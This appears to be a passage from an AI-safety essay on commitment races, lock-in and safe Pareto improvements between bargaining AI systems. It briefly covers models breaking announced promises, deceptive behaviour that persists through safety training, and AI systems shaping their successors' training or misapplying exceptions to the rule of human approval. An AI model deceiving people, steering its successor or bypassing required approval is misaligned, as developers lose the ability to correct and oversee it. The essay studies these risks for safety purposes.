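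Some of these habits changed with experience. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. But in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless someone volunteers, the share of announcements GPT-5.2 broke rose from 10% to more than 33% by the fifth round. In groups that mixed different models, some models treated announcements as binding and others as empty talk. The resulting gaps in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

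*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports smaller failures in a game where models contribute tokens to a common fund. Alibaba's Qwen made 143 explicit promises, for example to contribute 15 tokens, and broke about 19 of them. That rate, 13.3%, was roughly ten times that of any other model in the experiment.

This unreliability partly eases the worry about lock-in, because a model that readily abandons its announced commitments has not locked itself in by announcing them. But it also gives a system trying to convince rivals a reason to seek a way of committing that is stronger than its word. A model can also break its promises constantly while following the same decision rule each time, so these figures don't show whether the rule is easy to change.

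### Trained stances and successors

Developers can commit a system to a policy before it meets a rival, for example by training it to refuse every threat. They can reverse this with more training, and may not need much. In the experiment on Kimi K2.6, 70 training steps moved many of the model's stated views from EDT towards CDT.

Some trained tendencies are harder to remove. Shi and colleagues cite 2024 research by Hubinger and colleagues and by Greenblatt and colleagues as showing that deceptive behaviour can persist through safety training. This matters for lock-in because a developer who keeps full control of a model may still fail to remove a tendency from it. But deceptive behaviour is different from a decision rule, and a disposition to give in to threats might be harder or much easier to train away. Kimi's stated views are only slight evidence that it would be easier.

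Retraining also depends on somebody noticing the flaw. Hammond and colleagues warn that a negotiating agent trained against too narrow a range of opponents could be catastrophically overconfident when the stakes are high. It might do well in every test its developer thought to run, then treat an unfamiliar opponent's refusal as a bluff. If the developer had published the weights, it could correct its own copy but not the copies other people had downloaded.

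A system might pass on its stance by influencing the training of its successor. A CDT agent, for instance, would want a successor that takes one box only if the prediction is made after the agent has influenced the training. Hammond and colleagues mention two developments that could give a system this influence. AI research is becoming more automated, and developers may come to train models on data produced by other models.

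The amount of work a system does on its successor is a poor measure of this influence. A system could write nearly all the code that moves files between computers during training and have no effect on how the successor responds to blackmail. Another system might contribute only a few thousand sample negotiations and considerably change how the successor responds to threats. Even then, the successor might not learn the rule behind the examples. If every sample shows an agent refusing to pay a small ransom, the successor could learn to refuse all ransoms, or to refuse only when little is at stake.

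The developer usually has final control over a successor system, since it can test it, retrain it or decline to release it. But these checks weaken if the developer relies on the older system to design the tests. A system that does not identify its own approach to threats as a flaw is unlikely to test for that approach in its successor.

### How long a goal could last

Some flaws could do their damage within days. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the opposite extreme, in which artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can) preserves a set of goals for millions or billions of years. People die and institutions gradually reinterpret their founding documents, but a digital system can store exact copies of whatever specifies its goals and use error correction to repair any damage to them.

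Keeping more copies of a goal specification greatly reduces the chance of errors in it. Suppose the specification is a trillion bits long and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted in a year. Once a year, the system compares its copies and keeps the majority value for each bit. With three copies, an error persists only if the same bit is corrupted in at least two of them. The probability of this is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per bit, so about three bits go wrong each year. With seven copies, the same bit must be corrupted in at least four, and the probability falls to about 3.5 × 10⁻²³ per bit. The chance of even one wrong bit in a billion years is then about 3.5%. This assumes that copies fail independently, which would not hold if one attacker could reach all seven.

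Storing the specification is enough only if a system's goals are cleanly separate from the rest of its thinking. In a trained neural network, nobody can point to a file that contains the goals, and further learning might change them along with everything else. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests reloading the original AI system from time to time to check whether its successors, which have gone on learning, still keep to their original goals. The article compares this to asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court. It also notes that death has always limited how long any set of values or rulers could last, a limit that need not apply to digital minds.

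The same method could preserve a decision rule. A reloaded original that followed CDT would approve of successors that took both boxes on old predictions and report those that had started taking only one. But it would not know what had happened since its creators stored it. If its successors had stopped thinking in terms of probabilities, it might not be able to tell whether they still followed its rule. It would then have to either learn the new ideas, which might change its own views, or reject whatever it could not understand.

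*Until the stars burn out* objects that greater intelligence could shorten a lock-in. An AI system that values a state of affairs only as a means to something else should become more willing to end it as the system gets smarter and finds better means. The essay compares this to factory farming, which people might give up because technology makes it unnecessary or because they decide it conflicts with their values. A decision rule is a means of this kind on the capability-like account, so a system free to drop a bad rule eventually would. But on the value-like account, the system might keep the rule for its own sake and use its growing intelligence to protect it.

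Finnveden and his co-authors mention an extreme way to stop goals from drifting, by preventing all reasoning that might change them and so halting progress in philosophy. One reader doubted that a civilisation could do this and still advance technologically, because new technologies often raise philosophical questions, including how to use them safely. A system that refused to think about those questions could fall behind rivals that considered them, but without rivals it might lose very little by refusing.

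Small risks also add up over long periods. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that an accident, an attack or a change in the system's goals ends the lock-in, the lock-in has about an even chance of lasting 700 years and almost no chance of lasting 10,000. For an even chance of lasting a billion years, the annual risk would have to stay below about one in 1.4 billion. Error correction can repair damaged bits, but it doesn't protect against attackers or a change in the system's goals.

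Reliable storage also makes it easier to reverse a commitment. If someone archives a system just before it binds itself, that earlier version can be restored centuries later with its uncertainty intact, unless the bound version has destroyed the archive.

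## Ways to keep early commitments open to correction

Restoring an archived copy of a system can bring back its earlier views, but the system's commitment may already have done harm by then. Open-minded updatelessness is one of several methods researchers have proposed to make commitments correctable from the start. All of them face the problem that a rival has less reason to give way to a commitment its owner can easily revise.

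### Commitments with exceptions

The simplest safeguard is to write an exception into the commitment. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in April 2026, DiGiovanni describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both might lock in the demand before either discovers the clash. To try to resolve such a clash, each could commit with the exception that it will drop its demand if it discovers an incompatible one. But DiGiovanni points out that a rival who sees this exception can exploit it by demanding more. Each system therefore has a reason to leave the exception out.

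A reader of Kokotajlo's post was more hopeful about exceptions. The reader thought that people need strict oaths because they look for excuses and because others find complicated rules hard to check, but that advanced AI systems might manage rules with many exceptions. A system could even make an exception for a kind of rival it had never imagined, as long as that rival could predict how the system would react on meeting it.

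Kokotajlo replied that choosing the exceptions raises the same problem again, since the system may make one for a rival that will threaten it regardless. The reader thought only people and badly built systems would do this, since nothing that reliably takes one box in Newcomb's problem should give in. Kokotajlo answered that an EDT agent reliably takes one box and would still make the exception, because once it knows about the rival's commitment, it expects a better outcome if it gives in.

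A system could also commit to a procedure instead of a demand. It would agree with each future partner on a shared picture of the facts, using whatever both know by then, and then apply a fixed rule for dividing the gains. When the two systems share 100 hours on a computer, for example, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives 66.7 hours to System 1 if System 2 can use only 50. If System 2 turns out to have work for 80 hours, the same rule gives 55.6 hours to System 1 without either system revising a commitment, whereas a system committed to demanding 66.7 hours would still have to demand that amount.

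This lets the systems keep learning about the facts, but not about fairness. A system committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would still clash with one committed to the Nash solution. Kokotajlo also asked what would happen with an otherwise cooperative partner that didn't want to agree on a shared view of the facts. He thought the proposal might be reasonable, but he wanted a stronger reason to believe it was safe, because other commitments that had seemed good to him turned out to be dangerous.

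To cover such cases, the system could follow the procedure unless the other side gives reasons that convince a trusted part of the system that weighs arguments. Kokotajlo liked this idea, as long as this part reasons about principles and not about which conclusion would have the best results. Otherwise, "fighting would be terrible for both of us" would be a good reason to give in to any threat.

An exception for good arguments reduces bargaining power only if bad arguments succeed often enough. In Chicken, suppose one driver dares and gives the other a bad argument for swerving, which she accepts with probability *m*. He loses 10(1 − *m*) on average, compared with 1 if he swerves, so daring is better for him only if *m* is above 90%. But he may be able to keep trying new arguments. If each bad argument has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of eleven succeeds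 is 91%. She could limit how many arguments she hears, but she might then miss a good one.

Rivals can also leave a system no time for argument. Another reader of Kokotajlo's post compared this to haggling over a used car when the other side's offer lapses after ten computing cycles. The system can then use only answers it worked out in advance. If it gets one wrong, it might make amends by paying compensation and proving, at some expense, that the mistake was genuine. That doesn't help if the rival decided what to do by simulating the system for only 100 cycles and the apology would have come on the 101st.

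### A delay before commitments bind

A compulsory delay would give both sides time to notice a clash. A proposed protocol called Boomerang works as if a driver's steering wheel flew back to her after she threw it out, giving her a last chance to catch it. Agents make their commitments through a shared system, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body, which records when each one appeared. It has three basic rules:

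- A commitment binds only after a fixed period, and its owner can withdraw it until then.
- Before the period ends, the owner submits a final decision in a scrambled form that nobody else can read and the owner cannot later change. The owner reveals the decision once the period is over.
- An agent can make its decision depend on another agent's only if its own commitment binds later.

Suppose Alice and Bob play a version of Chicken in which both get −100 if they crash. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 10, and a driver who swerves gets −20. Their cars meet in three minutes, and commitments bind after one minute.

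| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:01 | Alice publishes a commitment to dare |
| 0:02 | Bob, who has not yet seen hers, publishes the same commitment |
| 0:53 | Bob submits a hidden decision to withdraw if Alice does not |
| 0:55 | Alice submits a hidden decision to stand firm |
| 1:04 | Bob reveals his decision |
| 1:07 | Alice reveals hers, which cancels Bob's commitment, and he swerves |

In an ordinary game, a crash would have been unavoidable after two seconds. Here Bob's conditional decision works well for him whatever Alice has decided. If she stands firm, he gets −20 instead of −100, and if she withdraws, he can dare and get 10. Alice can't be certain that Bob will decide this way. But if she withdraws, she has to swerve and gets −20, so she should stand firm unless she thinks the chance that he will dare regardless is above about 27%.

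The decisions have to stay hidden because otherwise the drivers would race to announce that they were standing firm. Anyone who learns a decision early can cancel the commitment, so Alice has good reason not to tell Bob her decision.

The delay also gives the drivers time to find a better deal. At 0:37, Bob might offer to stop if Alice does too, publicly declare her the braver driver, and pay her 1. She would get 11 instead of 10, and he would get −1 instead of −20. Alice will agree only if she can be sure that Bob will keep his word. So another rule lets her make her decision depend on his new commitment, with his permission, even though his becomes binding later than hers.

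Alice wins the original game because she was one second faster, so the protocol doesn't remove the reason to commit early. It is meant to limit the race to the very beginning. An agent that stops to think before committing will still come second and usually have to give way. The advantage is that the faster agent can also correct a hasty commitment if it notices the mistake in time.

How much a delay helps depends on its length. In the toy model above, where corrections arrive at a rate of 0.10 a month, the chance of locking in the flaw is 17%. If the system can withdraw each commitment for *T* months, that chance is multiplied by e^(−0.1*T*). It falls to 15% with a delay of one month, 9% with six months and 5% with a year. A one-minute delay could save two drivers but would do almost nothing for a system that needs months to see what is wrong with its decision rule. However, a longer delay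 gives up more bargaining power, because rivals can act before the commitment binds. And a system that has already fixed its standards for good reasoning will probably confirm its commitment however long it waits.

The protocol also fails if agents can easily commit elsewhere. Its designer considers this the hardest part and suggests persuading a few important players to adopt it first, before anyone knows who will have the advantage. Even then, an agent could announce its decision publicly and pay a reliable third party to submit it, so that no rival would know enough to cancel the commitment. An agent could also dare even after coming second, to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Anonymity would prevent agents from building such reputations, but it would also destroy good ones.

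### Postponing thought about rivals

Kokotajlo has suggested that a system could postpone thinking about one subject instead of postponing its commitments. It would make a cautious commitment to keep thinking about most things, including the theory of cooperation, but to consider what hostile agents might do only after it had found and adopted bargaining principles with good properties.

This fits the narrow exception to Good's theorem, since the system avoids only the kind of knowledge that rivals could use against it. It also keeps most of its bargaining power, because a rival who predicts its behavior cannot count on it to learn of his threat and give way. But it can still meet a rival who committed long ago. If that happens before it has settled on its principles, it has to act on what it believed beforehand, like the blindfolded driver.

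The plan also requires the system to study bargaining without imagining particular bargainers, which may be difficult. This problem arose for *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from 12 April 2025. The post argued that an agent could commit before looking at its rivals without having to hurry. On this view, the agent only has to commit before it simulates its rivals closely enough to read their commitments, and before its own reasoning becomes too long for them to simulate. Until then, it can think carefully about which demands are likely to be compatible.

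*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* also argued against fearing simple opponents who never back down, because such an opponent either is too stupid to have any power or was created by a more intelligent agent, who is then the real party to the bargain.

An agent that commits without looking needs a way to limit the damage if demands overlap. The post's rule for destroying part of both shares was meant to do this. Suppose a rival demands 70% of a pie, hoping to meet someone who asks for only 30%. If the agent only cut the rival's share to 49%, the rival would lose nothing by trying. Under the rule, the agent also destroys half a point of the rival's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If the rival leaves the agent with 30%, which is 21 points short, the rival gets at most 38.5%.

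The author soon became less confident, and by 13 April put the chance that the solution would work at 75%, because an agent deciding what to demand might accidentally imagine a rival accurately enough to be influenced by him. On 16 April, the author added a potentially fatal flaw. Agents seem to have no reason to refuse someone who made himself as unresponsive as a rock without thinking about their policies, so thoughtless commitments may still benefit those who make them.

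### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) also limits the damage when demands clash. Whatever outcome the agents' original strategies would have produced, an SPI leaves no agent worse off than that outcome would have. It doesn't require both sides to have similar ideas of fairness.

In the computer example, System 1 insists on a payoff of 2/3 and System 2 insists on a payoff of 1, so they reach no agreement and both get nothing. Suppose they arrange beforehand that if talks fail, System 1 will use 30 hours and System 2 will use 15. Each then gets 0.3.

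| What the systems do | Payoffs without the fallback | Payoffs with the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Both insist | (0, 0) | (0.3, 0.3) |
| Only System 1 insists | (2/3, 2/3) | (2/3, 2/3) |
| Only System 2 insists | (1/2, 1) | (1/2, 1) |
| Neither insists | (1/2, 2/3) | (1/2, 2/3) |

Neither system lowers its demand or accepts the other's definition of fairness. The fallback gives each system a gain of 0.3 if their commitments make a breakdown certain, and changes nothing if one of them would have given way.

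Two AI systems that would otherwise go to war could use the same approach by agreeing to honour the result of a simulated war. They would bargain exactly as before, and the simulation's winner would get what it would have won by fighting. DiGiovanni cites single combat as a historical precedent, though he thinks it differs from the AI case in important ways.

The earliest version of the idea, the surrogate goal, deals with threats. Suppose a system gives its successor an aversion to water pistols that is slightly stronger than its aversion to destruction. A blackmailer now does a little better by threatening to use a water pistol than by threatening to destroy the successor. The successor gives in about as often as it would have to a threat of destruction, so the blackmailer has almost no reason to change his demands. But if it refuses and he carries out the threat, it gets wet but survives,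 and he avoids whatever he would have lost by destroying it.

*Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, says that Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016 and that Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post the following year. Oesterheld and Conitzer published a more general theory of safe Pareto improvements in 2022. In their model, players hand a game over to delegates and have no probabilities for how the delegates will play it. The players can instead give the delegates a different game, chosen so that every player does at least as well as in the original game, under mild assumptions about how the delegates behave.

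Oesterheld has since pointed out a gap in the justification. The theory compares the new game only with letting the delegates play the original one, but a player might prefer a third set of instructions, such as bargaining harder. It can also be hard to tell whether an SPI exists. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, found efficient ways to do this in some settings but showed that other versions of the problem are NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

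### Trusting the other side not to demand more

An agent that loses less from a breakdown has more reason to risk one. If the two systems sharing the computer had made no vows, then without the fallback System 1 would insist only if it thought System 2 was at least 75% likely to give way. With the fallback, System 1 gets 2/3 if it insists and System 2 gives way, 0.3 if both insist, and 1/2 if it gives way itself, so its threshold drops to about 55%. System 2's threshold drops from 67% to about 52%.

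So System 2 might lose by agreeing to the fallback. Suppose it thinks that without one, System 1 has an 80% chance of giving way. Insisting is then worth 0.8. With the fallback, insisting is worth 0.86 if the chance stays at 80%, but only 0.72 if System 1 becomes less willing to give way and the chance drops to 60%. System 2 gains from the fallback only if the chance stays above about 71%. System 1 has a similar worry about System 2, so each has to trust that the other is bargaining no harder than it would without the fallback.

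DiGiovanni describes two ways to make this requirement precise. An agent satisfies "participation independence" if it makes the same demands whether or not its counterpart takes part in the SPI. It satisfies "foreknowledge independence" if its demands are the same as if it had known beforehand that the counterpart would not take part. Suppose an agent demands 60% from everybody, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that its counterpart would refuse an SPI. It satisfies participation independence, but it fails foreknowledge independence because its hope for an SPI raised its demand. Some researchers think foreknowledge independence is also necessary, though DiGiovanni says the exact argument for it is unclear.

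Either condition concerns what an agent would have done in circumstances that never arose, which is hard to verify. A surrogate goal might make verification easier, because a counterpart may only need to check that the successor has the new goal and the power to make its own decisions. But a surrogate goal may work only if the system adopts it before making other bargaining commitments. A successor that already cares about water pistols has a reason to keep its demands moderate, since it will suffer if a blackmailer uses one. If its creator fixes the demands first, knowing that future threats will target something the creator doesn't care about, the creator has much less reason for restraint.

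In 2024, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé set out conditions under which agents would each choose to use a safe Pareto improvement (SPI). Their agents bargain through programs that can respond to one another. A "renegotiation program" bargains as its owner intended, but if the talks fail and the other side also has such a program, it proposes less harmful outcomes and accepts one if the two sides' proposals match. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two agents negotiating over a successor's values. One demands 50% and the other 80%, and the second would normally trigger a doomsday device if the talks failed. With renegotiation programs, both keep their demands, and if the talks fail, both try to seize power but the device is not used.

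The agents must also settle on the same fallback. If System 1 proposes payoffs of (0.5, 0.3) while System 2 proposes (0.3, 0.6), they would be back to the original disagreement. DiGiovanni and his co-authors have each agent offer a set of fallbacks that are no better for the other side than giving way completely. In the computer example, System 1 would get 1/2 by giving way and System 2 would get 2/3. System 1 can therefore offer every fallback that gives System 2 at most 2/3, and System 2 every fallback that gives System 1 at most 1/2. The best fallback in both sets is (1/2, 2/3), which uses 83.3 of the 100 hours.

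This is much better than a breakdown, and neither system can use the offer to get more than it would have got by conceding. But it also makes trust more important, because each system now gets as much from a failed negotiation as from conceding, so neither has any reason of its own to concede. System 2 expected 0.8 when it thought System 1 would probably concede, but it gets only 2/3 if System 1 stops conceding.

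The 2024 result assumes that agents commit independently, can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments, and don't expect rivals who refuse SPIs to bargain harder against those who use them. These assumptions might fail if rivals react to the mere fact that an agent uses SPIs. One of the paper's algorithms also needs revision, because it offers a fallback unconditionally and so gives a counterpart little to lose by being aggressive. DiGiovanni expects a conditional offer to fix this but has not yet confirmed it formally. According to another 2026 post, summarised in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research*, an agent's wish to signal aggressiveness can also be an obstacle. Presumably, refusing a safer form of conflict can make an agent look more willing to fight.

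### What developers can decide now

DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use SPIs without special effort by developers, but he isn't confident enough to rely on this. Early systems or the people in charge of them might rule out SPIs by mistake. For example, a system that had committed to inflicting real losses on bullies could not accept a fallback that gave both sides 0.3.

A sensible safety rule could have the same effect. Suppose developers forbid a system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal, because nobody would be left to approve it. DiGiovanni suggests making an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult any humans. He considers the added risk minimal, but the system would have to decide whether the exception applied, and a flawed system might apply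 it when it shouldn't.

Developers also influence the attitudes a system starts with. DiGiovanni advises against relying only on training systems to make fair demands and sometimes refuse unfair ones, since the systems' ideas of fairness may be incompatible. He would leave most questions about bargaining strategy to more capable AI systems and have people focus on putting something like an SPI in place before it is needed. Kokotajlo agrees that people can postpone many of these questions, and thinks early AI systems can too.

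Leaving these questions to later systems works only if those systems are better at answering them. DiGiovanni has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material. He also warns that attitudes to decision theory don't correct themselves, so early attitudes could affect what later systems do even if nobody has locked them in. Wei Dai suggests having AI systems learn from people with better intuitions about these problems, such as AI safety researchers, because one-boxing is popular among them. A causal decision theorist would take that popularity as a sign of worse intuitions. Dai also suggests working out how people make progress in philosophy, so that AI systems can improve on it, but he doubts there is a simple answer.

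Developers can test a system before giving it the power to make binding commitments. The agenda proposes checking whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, misunderstand what an SPI is, or express too much confidence about questions that experts still dispute. Another test is whether a model looks for relevant information before a high-stakes decision when it has the time and tools. The researchers plan to start with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that can delegate to other agents. They also plan to give models good material about SPIs to see whether their behaviour improves. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior & reasoning* sets out an initial workflow for this research and a rough account of which failures are unambiguous.

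DiGiovanni expects clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining tests, and is unsure how much we can learn about future models from current ones. He is also wary of using the results to change how systems bargain in general. For instance, a system that learned to put off every commitment might adopt a surrogate goal too late for it to work. He therefore focuses on narrow mistakes and on low-effort precautions, such as including good explanations of SPIs in training data and giving developers a checklist of ways they might rule SPIs out.

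Finally, developers can decide which commitments humans must be able to revise. Keeping this power makes those commitments somewhat less credible, but a rival may still give way if he isn't sure that anyone will intervene, as in the case of the driver whose friend has a spare steering wheel. Developers could also set different rules for different commitments. For example, a system might be free to sign a contract that expires in a month but need human approval to delete its backups or make a threat that nobody could call off.
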